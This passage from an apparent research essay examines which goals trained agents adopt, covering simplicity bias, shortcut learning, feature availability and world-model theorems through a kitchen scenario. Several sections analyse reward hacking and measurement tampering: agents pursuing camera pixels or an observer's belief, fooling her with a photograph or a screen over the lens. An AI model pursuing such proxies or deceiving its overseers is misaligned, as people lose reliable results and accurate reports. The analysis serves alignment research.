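L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the model's predictions are imperfect. The simplest model is favored when there is little data. A more complex but more accurate model is favored once N exceeds ΔL/ΔD, the number of extra bits needed to describe it divided by the number of bits it saves per example.

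To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, while the digit's colour gave a simpler but less reliable clue. They varied the clues' reliability and complexity, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the amount of data at which networks switched from one clue to the other and the amount their theory predicted. It isn't clear that the theory also covers the seven-band networks, which had enough data to learn the complex features perfectly and still didn't use them.

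Suppose in the kitchen, the distal goal takes 200 bits more to describe than the input-side goal. If photographs of apricots sometimes lead an agent with the input-side goal to do the wrong thing, with an average penalty equivalent to 0.02 bits per episode, the distal goal becomes favored after 10,000 episodes. If there are no photographs, ΔD is zero and the distal goal never becomes favored, because on this theory any difference in description length, however small, decides between goals that perform equally well.

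### How far people can change the bias

The simplicity bias depends on a network's design. Earlier work traced much of it to ReLU, a popular activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for better activation functions for particular tasks. On images that combined MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, a ReLU network relied entirely on the digits. When only the photographs were informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10 percent expected from guessing. Activation functions designed to do so could steer networks towards either part of the image, but after long enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits. For ordinary image classification, a search that started from ReLU found a similar function, so there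 was little to gain by changing the bias.

A year later, many of the same researchers studied transformers in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the main nonlinear steps in a small transformer with curves fitted to a particular task. On some arithmetic tasks, the new designs learned two to three times faster. Few of the benefits carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the designs did worse than a standard transformer. For text and code, the gains were small but transferred better. Standard transformers therefore have a bias that suits language fairly well, and engineers who train language models have little reason to replace it.

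The training algorithm also affects which features a network uses. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, a newer and faster algorithm. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit, so that a network could classify the image by the digit's shape or by the pixel. They tested which it used by pairing each digit with the wrong pixel. The network trained with SGD relied mostly on the shape, and the one trained with Muon relied mostly on the pixel.

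This is awkward for premise 1, because a rule that checks ten pixel positions is about as simple as an image classifier can be. Dragutinović and colleagues explain the result by the strength of the features. SGD learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, while Muon learns them all at once. When they made the pixel brighter, which hardly changes the length of the rule's description, SGD became more prone than Muon to rely on it.

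Other common practices also favor simplicity. For example, according to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), keeping a network's weights small already amounts to a very strong preference for functions with short descriptions. Premise 1 is a reasonable default for standard networks if "simplest" means simplest for the network's architecture and training algorithm.

### Simple goals and simple policies

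Premise 2 is about the step from functions to goals. A network's weights encode a policy, and a goal can be far simpler than any policy that pursues it well. Checkmate can be defined in a sentence, but a network needs a great many weights to achieve it against a strong opponent.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a write-up of a 2022 conversation at a summer school on AI alignment, asks whether agents adopt the goal that takes the fewest parameters to encode. The two participants suspected that they do, for a geometric reason. In a network with only three weights, the settings that work form a surface if a goal fixes one weight, and a line if it fixes two. A training algorithm moving through this space is more likely to reach the surface than the line.

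According to a footnote, the weights really encode policies. The participants expected simple goals to allow simple policies, roughly of the form "do what maximizes this goal", and complex goals to allow only complex ones. They suggested experiments, such as perturbing a trained network many times and retraining it to see how many dimensions the solutions occupy, but didn't have time to run any.

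The first half of the footnote is right in one sense. An agent could consist of a goal, a model of the world and a planner that searches for actions to achieve the goal. The description length of its policy is then at most

K(policy) ≤ K(goal) + K(world model) + K(planner) + c

where c is a small constant for connecting the parts. If two agents share the same planner and world model, any difference between these limits comes from their goals. But the agents may need different world models, as an agent that pursues button presses must know about the button. Description length also ignores running time. A planner may be short to describe and still need more steps of computation than a network can carry out before it has to act.

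The second half fails in a limited environment. A goal with a hundred exceptions needs only a simple policy if none of the exceptions comes up. Training in the kitchen might produce habits, such as reaching for anything round and orange and dropping it on the plate, without any separate representation of a goal. How those habits carry over to a new kitchen determines which goal best predicts the agent's choices there, and that goal may not be the simplest one that fitted the training.

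A reply to the write-up proposed thinking about "kinetics rather than energetics", meaning that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how many parameter settings implement each solution. One of the write-up's examples supports this. An agent was rewarded for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. It first chopped them indiscriminately, then learned to chop only when more than six were left. It gave up the simpler behaviour because the more complex one earned more reward. In the intact kitchen nothing earns more, so the agent might keep the first goal that works.

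The bright-pixel experiment supports the reply. SGD and Muon had the same competing solutions available, and the same number of weight settings implemented each solution. Networks trained with the two optimizers still relied on different features, so the number of weight settings can't fully explain which features a network uses.

### Are nearby goals simpler?

Premise 3 is true in at least one kind of kitchen. Suppose the camera is bolted to the wall, the light never changes, and every apricot looks the same and ends up in the same spot. An agent with an input-side goal needs only a test such as "these hundred pixels are orange". An agent with the distal goal gets the same pixels, so it needs that test or a similar one. It also needs a way to infer whether an apricot made the pixels orange, for instance by checking for a photograph in front of the lens. That extra inference makes its goal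 longer to describe. If nobody uses a photograph during training, the inference never improves the agent's performance, and the argument from simplicity predicts an input-side goal.

The result depends on the apricot having a fixed appearance. If its appearance varied, an input-side goal would have to cover every view of an apricot, and could take longer to describe than a goal about apricots.

In another experiment by Marty and colleagues, a feature made of raw pixels was more complex than the shape of a digit. They added a small pattern, drawn from a bank of random patterns, to the rightmost column of each image. The patterns helped predict the correct answer, but a network had to memorise the bank to use them. Networks relied on the digit's shape when they had a moderate amount of data, and switched to the patterns only when they had more. A larger bank delayed the switch. Simplicity here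 favoured the digit's shape, which can stay the same across many arrangements of pixels, over a fixed arrangement, which is the crudest kind of input-side feature.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems probably rely on superficial features that work only in the training context. This doesn't establish premise 3, though it may seem to support it. A superficial feature needn't be close to the sensor, and the wall in CoinRun isn't. Most examples of networks that learn simple but wrong features are like the wall. They are evidence that simple features are often the wrong ones, which is a different claim from premise 3.

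The case for premise 3 is even weaker on the feedback branch. The goal "the observer believes that an apricot is on the plate" includes everything in "an apricot is on the plate" and adds an observer and her belief. Where the two goals differ, an agent pursuing the first has to model what the observer can see and what would fool her, and such a model is complex.

The button press is a simpler state than the observer's belief, and perhaps simpler than an apricot on a plate. But the agent's arm is too short to reach the button in training, so it can get a press only by putting an apricot on the plate and letting the observer react. An agent that plans to get presses has to know how to supply apricots and that apricots lead to presses, while an agent that pursues apricots only has to know how to supply them. Although a press may be the simpler goal, pursuing it takes a more complex policy. Premise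 2 is therefore false of the button, even if premise 3 is true of it, and simplicity favours the apricot.

That changes if the agent receives its past reward as an input. "Make this number go up" is a short goal, and the agent can learn what raises the number without knowing anything about observers or buttons. Prior training could also change the ranking. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned from varied data needs fewer additional bits to reach a complex solution. A language model that has read about both apricots and the people who grade AI systems may need few additional bits to learn either goal, and the length of a goal's description from scratch would then poorly predict which one it learns.

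## Availability and shortcut learning

Two features with equally long descriptions can differ in availability, the term researchers use for how easily a network extracts a feature from its input. A red square that fills half an image and a red square of nine pixels have similar descriptions, but a network will usually come to rely on the larger one. Researchers have studied availability mostly in image classifiers, and mostly to explain why those classifiers learn shortcuts.

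### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in more challenging conditions. A shortcut works on new images of the same kind as the training images and fails only when the images differ systematically from the training set. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a rule fits the training images but fails on new images of the same kind.

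The essay's toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Either position or shape was enough to classify every image correctly, so the training data didn't favour one over the other. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Some networks trained on real photographs recognised cows by the grass around them. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but it had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to guess from how common pneumonia was there.

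These cases are from 2020 or earlier, and they show only that shortcuts happen, not why. A network might use grass to recognize cows because it predicts cows well, because it is easy to pick out, or for both reasons.

### Separating predictivity from availability

To pull the two apart, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built data sets in which they could set each one independently. Predictivity is how well a feature predicts the correct label. Their procedure goes as follows:

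1. Pick a label y, either +1 or −1.
2. Draw two hidden numbers, a "shortcut" feature z_s and a "core" feature z_c, from bell curves with means y·μ_s and y·μ_c and a standard deviation of 1. The larger μ is, the more often the number's sign matches the label. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90 percent, and 1.04 gives 85 percent.
3. Multiply each number by an amplification α and lay it along its own random direction w in a 100-dimensional input, so that x = α_s·w_s·z_s + α_c·w_c·z_c. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more prominent in the input without making it a better predictor.
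4. Train a network on 3,200 such inputs, then test it on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, many of which have the two features pointing to different labels.

Even a perfect statistician would make some use of the shortcut, because it carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with an ideal classifier, which for data of this form they could find by a standard method called linear discriminant analysis. They scored reliance from −1 (core feature only) to 1 (shortcut only) and defined

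shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

In most of the experiments, the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. At that correlation, with predictivities of 90 and 85 percent, the ideal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. This ratio doesn't depend on how much either feature is amplified, so any effect of amplification on a network is a departure from the ideal.

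Amplification had a large effect. When both features were 90 percent predictive, networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one network had a bias of 0.53. When the shortcut was 85 percent predictive and 64 times as amplified as the core feature, the bias grew with depth. Among networks with two layers of 128 units, trained on equally predictive features with the shortcut amplified 32 times, the ReLU and tanh networks had a larger bias than the linear one. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce the bias, while linear networks stayed fairly close to the ideal.

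Hermann and colleagues explain the difference with a mathematical approximation. As a network gets very wide, training it becomes equivalent to a simpler method that labels a new input by comparing it with the training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity called the neural tangent kernel. They calculated how much the resulting predictions change when someone rescales one feature slightly. In a linear network, the predictions are equally sensitive to both features at any amplification. In a ReLU network with two layers, they are more sensitive to the shortcut if

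α_s·μ_s > α_c·μ_c

and more sensitive to the core feature if the inequality goes the other way. Amplification can therefore make up for weak prediction. At 85 against 90 percent, a shortcut needs only about 1.24 times the amplification to come out ahead. The inequality gives the direction of the lean and not its size. Its derivation also assumes that the examples of each class lie close together.

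Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call that last assumption risky, because real data are spread out. They show that with spread-out data even a linear network leans on whichever feature marks the bigger group of examples. In the simplest case, the weight on group k is

w_k = π_k·m_k / (v + π_k·m_k²)

where π_k is the group's share of the data, m_k is its centre's distance from the origin and v is the average variance. If m_k is 1 and v is 0.5, groups with 90 and 10 percent of the data get weights of 0.64 and 0.17. If v is zero, both get a weight of 1.

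This need not contradict the result for linear networks, because the two teams measured different things. Lim and colleagues' weights are those of the best linear fit to the training data, so the common feature gets extra weight because that reduces the error, an effect closer to selection pressure. Hermann and colleagues subtract what an ideal classifier would do before calling anything a bias, so the effect they measure is closer to inductive bias.

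Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape was four times the size of the other but less predictive. They then used Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds. The bird predicted the label 99 percent of the time. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on mismatched photographs fell by much more than an ideal classifier's would have. The network relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, or when they altered the background by removing patches or colour, blurring it or adding noise. Pretraining on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, also made the network rely more on the bird, though changes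 to the background still made a difference.

### How one feature starves another

Why would a network that has learned one good feature not go on to learn a second? *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, worked out a more general version for cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers. With this loss, the strength of an example's pull on the weights is

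1/(1 + eᵐ)

where m is the margin, or how strongly the network's output favours the correct label. The pull is 0.5 when the network is undecided and shrinks towards zero as it becomes confident. It makes no difference which feature produced the confidence.

Suppose every training example has a strong feature of size 3 and a weak feature of size 1, and both always point to the correct label. The network's margin is 3a + b, where the weights a and b start at zero. Gradient descent changes a three times as fast as b, so when the margin reaches 5, a is 1.5 and b is 0.5. The strong feature then contributes 4.5 to the margin and the weak one 0.5. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has by then shrunk in size to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller than at the start, so b has almost stopped growing. Without the strong feature, b would have to reach 5 to give the same margin.

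If the strong feature later points the wrong way, the margin becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the network gives the wrong label with 98 percent confidence. Increasing the strong feature's size from 3 to 5 makes this worse by reducing the weak feature's contribution from 0.5 to 0.19, with the margin in training still 5. This fits Pezeshki and colleagues' definition of starvation, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked.

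Their best-known test uses coloured MNIST digits. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour matches the label 80 or 90 percent of the time in training but only 10 percent of the time in testing. Ordinary training gave 23.7 percent accuracy on the test. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which limits the network's confidence, raised this to 68.4 percent. The network with the penalty still learned the colours, but it learned the shapes too. Given colour alone, both versions scored 9.4 percent, as expected of a network that relies on a misleading colour.

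This is good evidence that one feature can suppress another, but weak evidence of a bias towards colour. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the examples, so a model using only shape could reach at most 75 percent accuracy in training, less than one using only colour. Even an ideal learner would have relied on colour. They also tuned their method on the test conditions, as others who use this data set do.

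Starvation under cross-entropy cannot fully explain the effect of availability either. Hermann and colleagues trained their networks on squared error and still found a strong bias. Lim and colleagues show that with squared error, the penalty on large outputs does not change a linear network's decisions.

### Texture or shape?

The longest-running dispute about availability is over whether image classifiers rely on texture or shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.1 percent for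 ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and between 17 and 43 percent for three other networks.

The same team found that much of this reliance on texture came from the training data. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for the task. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81 percent of the time. They also tested a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The correct label was among its top five predictions for 70 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 10 percent of repainted ones. Texture therefore predicts ImageNet labels very well, and a network may rely on it as much for its predictivity as for its availability.

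Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, so the images contained far more texture than shape. The texture also carried over colours and bits of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They removed one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, or used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the original.

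| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

By these numbers, the basic ResNet-50 depends mostly on local shape. Modern training removes much of that dependence without changing the architecture. CLIP, which learned by matching images to captions, comes close to the human profile.

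The comparison between cues isn't quite fair, though. By the team's measures, a smoothing filter with almost the same settings left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A cue that loses more of its content will look more important. The comparisons down each column are more reliable, since everyone saw the same images.

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. The medical networks relied more on colour and the aerial ones more on texture. With the same architecture, the features a network relied on varied with the kind of data.

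*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still measures a preference, but uses new images in which people and networks can recognise both the shape and the texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49, essentially no preference, on the new ones. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of large pretrained vision models, preferred shape. Kim and colleagues also note that the old score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent.

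Researchers disagree about whether the bias has gone. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, maintain that artificial vision still relies heavily on texture. Part of their evidence comes from the older images that Burgert and Kim's teams criticise, but they also tested models on scenes arranged to form a hidden shape. GPT-4o named the shape 15 percent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21 percent, though both models are now old. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used its own conflict test and found that standard vision networks still mostly follow texture, and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape.

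Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images that began blurred, faint and nearly colourless and gradually gained sharpness, contrast and colour, following the development of human eyesight from birth to age 25. Its shape score rose from 0.34 to 0.90. In a separate comparison, developing contrast alone gave 0.73 and developing sharpness alone gave 0.41. Mixing up the order of the stages weakened the effect, so it matters when a network is exposed to a feature, as well as how often.

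Other training methods and even instructions can shift the preference. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models that learn to generate images favor shape more than ordinary classifiers do. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that models that take both images and text favor shape by default, but that a prompt can move them towards texture. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the texture information must already have been available. *The Shape of Events* (2026) cautions that preferring a cue when cues conflict doesn't prove that a network needs it.

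### Is the nearer feature the more available one?

Neither side of the texture dispute was arguing about closeness to the sensor, since an elephant's skin and outline are both properties of the elephant. Many famous shortcuts, such as the grass and the hospital's metal token, are objects in the world, as is the wall in CoinRun.

Still, there is a reason to expect input-side features to be more available. Besides varying amplification, Hermann and colleagues hid a feature by passing it through several layers of random nonlinear functions, so that a network had to undo the scrambling to recover it. Networks relied more on lightly scrambled features than on heavily scrambled ones of the same amplification. The world scrambles distal features in a similar way. Light, shadow, distance and objects in front of an apricot alter its appearance before it reaches the agent's pixels, whereas the brightness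 of a particular pixel arrives unaltered. In the stars-and-moons example, position is an input-side feature because it depends on where in the frame the shape falls, and the network did rely on it more than on shape.

But that network connected every pixel to every unit. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a convolutional network's design would have kept it from taking that shortcut. An engineer can therefore make an input-side feature much less available just by choosing a different architecture.

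Some features are almost impossible for a network to extract even though they depend only on the input. *Sometimes less is more* trains networks to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s in a hidden half of its positions. A transformer that saw fresh examples at each of 10,000 training steps failed once the strings were longer than 10 bits. A transformer trained for the same number of steps on a fixed set of 80,000 18-bit strings got 50.6 percent of those training examples right, about what guessing would give.

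In another of the paper's experiments, one such feature was always right and competed with five shorter ones that were each right 60 percent of the time. With 8,000 examples, the transformer and a simpler network both struggled to use the perfect feature when it was 10 bits or longer, though they could use somewhat longer ones when the competing features were only 2 bits long. Across the experiments, low availability hurt the performance of the transformer more than that of the simpler network, while noise hurt it less. The two networks differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause.

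Distal features can also be easy to learn. Grass that fills a photograph is highly available because there is so much of it. A tiny printed mark in the corner may exist only in the image file, which makes it closer to the network, but it can be harder to pick up. Lim and colleagues measured this by adding square patches to MNIST digits, and found that the shortcut was more available with a patch of 7 by 7 pixels than with a single pixel. In the apricot kitchen, a large apricot in good light might be more available than the glare on the lens, and probably even more so to a network pretrained on photographs of fruit.

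Nearness to the sensor is only one influence on a goal's availability, and size, contrast or earlier training can outweigh it. If an agent pursued pixels, the experimenter would have to match the availability of the pixel goal and the alternative before attributing the result to nearness.

### From features to goals

All of these experiments used classifiers, which have no goals. A classifier labels an image, and the label does not affect its next input, so it never has to choose between an action that puts an apricot on the plate and one that only puts apricot-like pixels in the camera.

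An agent can use a feature without pursuing it, as with the score on a game's screen. For example, an agent that finds apricots by looking for orange patches might carry an orange ball towards the plate, then put it down once it feels the rubber. The shortcut explains why the agent picked up the ball, but putting it down is evidence of a distal goal. Similarly, an agent's preference for one colour over another doesn't by itself show whether the agent is pursuing the colour or using it to find something else.

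Inferring an agent's goals from availability requires a reason to think that the agent evaluates outcomes with its most available features. Some reinforcement-learning systems provide one because they include a critic, a network that learns to predict future reward from what the agent observes. The critic's training resembles a classifier's, so it probably favours available features too. If orange pixels are the easiest sign that reward is coming, the critic may rate a photograph of an apricot held up to the camera as highly as a real one. An agent that chooses actions by the critic's ratings would then lift the photograph, and would have an input-side goal by the causal definition. In systems without a critic, availability would have to act through the agent's habits, and it is less clear what goal would best describe the result.

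Starvation may also occur in reinforcement learning. Many methods strengthen an action according to how much better it did than the average attempt. Once every attempt in the kitchen earns the reward, no attempt beats the average and the updates stop, which would help keep the first workable goal in place.

All of this concerns the input branch. A classifier's features are properties of its input, whereas the observer presses the button after the agent has acted, so the press isn't in the pixels the agent used to decide. The exception is when the feedback, or a sign of it, appears in the input. Pezeshki and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a network learns from a chess book where a red arrow marks the best move in each position. The network can learn chess or learn to follow arrows, and both give perfect results on the book. Following arrows is far easier, and once the network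 can do it, nothing pushes it to learn chess. The arrow puts the feedback in the input. An agent that could see its observer reaching for the button, or read its own past rewards, would have a similar shortcut.

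## Why a network might settle on the distal state

The case that networks favor goals close to the sensor is strongest in a kitchen where nothing varies, with one camera, one light and identical apricots. Most useful agents have to work in more varied places, where a goal defined by pixel patterns would need a long list of them. Variety also pushes an agent to learn how its surroundings work. An agent built on a pretrained network may also have a concept of an apricot before anyone rewards it for fetching one. These are the best reasons to expect distal goals, but each has a flaw.

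### One apricot, many pictures

An apricot's appearance changes with the angle and light, so an agent whose goal is a list of acceptable pictures needs a new entry for each appearance. If the goal is instead about the fruit, the agent needs one description of it and rules for how shape, position and light produce an image. The description and rules together also cover appearances the agent has never seen.

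Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that:

- one picture, good enough to compare with the camera's pixels, takes 600 bits
- a description of an apricot's shape and colouring takes 4,000 bits
- the rules that turn objects and light into pixels take 20,000 bits

The list takes 600 bits for each of N viewpoints, while the distal description takes 24,000 bits regardless of N. They are the same length at N = 40, and the distal description is shorter for any larger N. Twelve angles in five kinds of light already make 60 appearances, which would take 36,000 bits to list.

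The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Distal description is shorter from |
|---|---|
| Every picture costs 600 bits | 41 viewpoints |
| Pictures share detail, so each one after the first costs 200 bits | 119 viewpoints |
| Every picture costs 600 bits, but the agent has already learned the rules for other purposes | 7 viewpoints |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a capable agent, since anything that handles cups and spoons needs the same rules. Marty and colleagues' result with memorised patterns also suggests that long lists are hard to learn.

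Instead of a list or a full account of apricots, a network could learn a test for anything round and orange. This test might take 1,500 bits and work from nearly every angle. If its mistakes add an average of 0.1 bits per episode, Marty and colleagues' formula favours the full description only after 22,500/0.1 = 225,000 episodes. If no oranges or rubber balls turn up in training, the test makes no mistakes, so the formula never favours the full description.

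A worse problem for the argument is that an input-side goal can use the same rules. Specifying "The camera shows what it would show if an apricot were on the plate" takes 24,000 bits, plus perhaps 50 more to apply the rules to the camera. Compression rules out the list but not this goal. Perceptual constancy had a similar limit in the case of the philosophers' toad.

An agent with this goal would be hard to distinguish from one with the distal goal. If it can move its camera, a photograph won't satisfy the goal for long, because a flat picture doesn't change with the viewing angle the way a real apricot does. Something like a screen over the lens, showing an apricot that turns as the camera moves, would be needed to satisfy this goal but not the distal one.

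Whether the distal goal or the best input-side goal is simpler depends on how the agent makes predictions. Some agents first predict where objects will be and then work out what the camera will show, so a goal about objects doesn't need the second step. Others predict the next image directly from the previous one, so a goal about objects needs an extra step to find them in the image. Compression therefore strongly favors the distal goal over crude input-side goals, but favors it at most slightly over the best input-side goal.

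### Agents that must have a model of the world

The last row of the table applies only if the agent has already learned how its surroundings work. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents with a certain range of abilities must have learned this.

Their agent receives an instruction made up of as many as n sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. It has a failure rate of δ if its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They show that the agent's choices are enough to work out an estimate whose error is at most

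√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an apricot released above the plate lands on it 80 percent of the time, and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1. The error is then at most 0.06 if the agent can handle 101 sub-goals, and at most 0.019 if it can handle 1,001.

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we tell the agent either to pull the left lever and then have at most 70 of its next 100 releases land on the plate, or to pull the right lever and have more than 70 land. About 80 will land, so a competent agent pulls the right lever. If the threshold is 90 instead, it pulls the left one. Its choice flips at a threshold close to 80, so the probability that a release lands must be close to 0.8. We can infer this without looking inside the network or knowing how its designers trained it.

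The guarantee requires the agent to be fairly good at every goal in the set, which real agents aren't. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of them failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered models with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that optimise only immediate outcomes are exempt. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve on the next step, but the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. Roughly, it needs to know which action works best but not how often that action works. An apricot agent that received a separate reward for each small movement of its arm could also be exempt.

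The theorem also assumes a finite world with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out a kitchen where apricots rot, since the agent can't make them fresh again. Most importantly for distal goals, the theorem assumes that the agent observes the complete state. If the "state" is just the camera's image, the theorem guarantees only a model of how one image follows another, not a model of the objects in front of the camera.

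Later work relaxes this assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. Nobody could recover the model, however, if every state produced the same observation. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) limits the guarantee to the transitions involved in goals the agent is good at, so an agent could have an accurate model of fruit and a poor one of buttons.

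Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, come closest to the problem of the wax apricot. They consider two situations that look identical but call for different actions, and prove that the memory of any agent that does well in both must differ between them. The difference, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), is at least

1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ · γᵗ · g)

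Here ε is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result, ρ is the probability that it reaches the situation, γᵗ is the discount on rewards that come t steps later, and g is how much the agent loses by choosing wrongly. There is one η for each situation.

Suppose an agent has handled the fruit in two bowls, one of real fruit and one of wax, and must now make jam. If it always reaches this point, discounting is negligible, the wrong choice reduces its return by 1, and its expected return is 0.05 below the optimum, then its memories of the two cases must differ by at least 0.9. But if its job is to earn a button press from an observer who can't tell wax from fruit, the same action is best in both cases, and the theorem doesn't require its memories to differ. An agent trained on many jobs is more likely to learn the distinction than one trained only to supply apricots.

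An earlier theorem covers more of the causal chain. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that keeps making good decisions after someone changes its environment, for example by shifting an object or adding noise to a variable, and that knows which change was made. If the agent stays optimal under all such local changes and mixtures of them, then in almost all environments its decisions are enough to infer the causes and probabilities of everything upstream of its utility, the quantity it is trying to maximise. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the inferred model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

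The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as judging whether there is an apricot on the plate. According to Yamin and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the approach in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect it.

These theorems don't show that a network will favour distal goals, because they also apply to an agent that wants button presses. The apricot, the observer's view and her judgement are all upstream of the button, so by Richens and Everitt's theorem such an agent must model all three if it is sufficiently robust. An agent that wants apricots also has a model of apricots, so finding that model doesn't reveal which of the two goals an agent has.

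Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can serve any well-defined objective, much as a burglar and a security guard can use the same floor plan. They also caution that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

The theorems still matter when comparing how many bits each goal requires. If a generally competent agent needs the world model whatever its goal, then specifying the distal goal takes only the extra bits needed to pick out apricots in that model.

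### Picking out a concept the network already has

Those extra bits could be very few. If a pretrained network represents a million concepts, pointing to one of them takes about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000). Training would then only have to connect the agent's choices to its existing concept of an apricot, without building that concept from pixels.

In 2022, the alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed an account of this kind of learning called shard theory. On their account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and an agent doesn't automatically come to want reward itself. In one of their examples, a baby tastes juice, which sets off a reward signal in her brain. The signal strengthens the thoughts that led her to the juice, which were about juice. She acquires a "shard", a disposition that steers her toward juice when it seems to be available.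 She doesn't know that her brain has reward circuits, so she had no plan involving them for the signal to strengthen. By the same reasoning, an agent that already had a concept of apricots would come to pursue apricots.

This is a good argument against feedback-side goals early in training, because if a network knows nothing about the button, reward can't strengthen a plan to get it pressed. The argument is weaker against input-side goals, because whenever the agent sees an apricot, there is also an orange patch in its pixels, and reward may strengthen computations about both.

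Pretraining can weaken the argument for the distal goal as well as support it, because a network trained on text about graders has pointers to them too. "The observer believes there is an apricot" might still need two pointers, one to the belief and one to the apricot, in which case the distal goal would take 20 fewer bits to specify. But the network may already have a concept of what people think, which could reduce that advantage.

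Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) raise this possibility for language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They expect "what humans think" to be a very prominent concept in such models. The models' training text contains no correct answers that took more than human understanding to find, so where people would be fooled, a prompt is likely to bring out the human opinion instead of the truth.

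Contrary to shard theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, argued in 2022 that nobody knows how to use loss functions, sensory data or rewards to aim a system's goals at particular things in its environment, rather than at fairly shallow functions of the data and the reward. He added that even a system that perfectly pursued some function of a webcam's input would be unsafe if it were powerful enough, because some ways of making a webcam show the right thing are disastrous.

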